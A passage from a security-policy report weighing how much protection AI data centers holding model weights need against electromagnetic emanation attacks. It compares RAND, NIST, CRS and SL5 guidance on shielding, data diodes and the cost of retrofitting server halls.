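Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a design that it says operators could build with proven technology. It is for running finished models, not training them, and operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. The design relies on strict separation between systems and on data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. A data diode stops an attacker from sending the weights back along the same cable but does not stop a radio signal. RAND's summary of the design does not mention emanations.

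NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft for public comment, concentrates on access, management, computing and storage. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, NIST leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to a related project. Most defenses against emanation collection, including guarded land, shielded rooms and filtered power lines, belong to those subjects.

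The Foundation for American Innovation found that current data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations outside classified facilities. It suggests that operators adapt NIST's general catalog of security controls to AI. The catalog already has a control for emanations, which the SL5 standard adopts, so the main task is to decide where it should apply and how strict it should be.

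The Congressional Research Service offers the strongest reason to give emanations a low priority. Its memo, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, says that ordinary hacking usually gives attackers the data directly, so they need indirect methods only in unusual cases. It adds that the equipment is easy to buy, but that less is known about what skill an attacker needs or how well research demonstrations work in real conditions.

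The known cases support this view. RAND says that at least one leading AI model, and arguably two, leaked irreversibly. Its examples are models from Meta and Mistral that leaked after the companies had shared them with outsiders. None of RAND's examples of side-channel attacks is an operation against an AI laboratory. One is a CIA operation against an Egyptian embassy's cipher machine, probably the Montevideo case that Philip Agee described.

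But the memo's argument depends on hacking remaining easy. SL5 would cut the most sensitive systems off from outside networks, which would make emanations more attractive to an attacker with few other ways in. Boak predicted a similar shift in 1973. Even by the memo's account, a foreign service might sometimes prefer passive collection because it is less likely to be detected.

Most laboratories still need to close easier routes of attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group behind the SL5 standard, says that current best practice does not reach SL5. RAND generally advises laboratories to complete one level of protection before paying for the next, but it makes an exception for measures that take years. Shielding is one of these. A laboratory can give its staff hardware security keys within weeks, but adding shielding to a data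 hall already full of servers may require shutting the hall down and rebuilding it.
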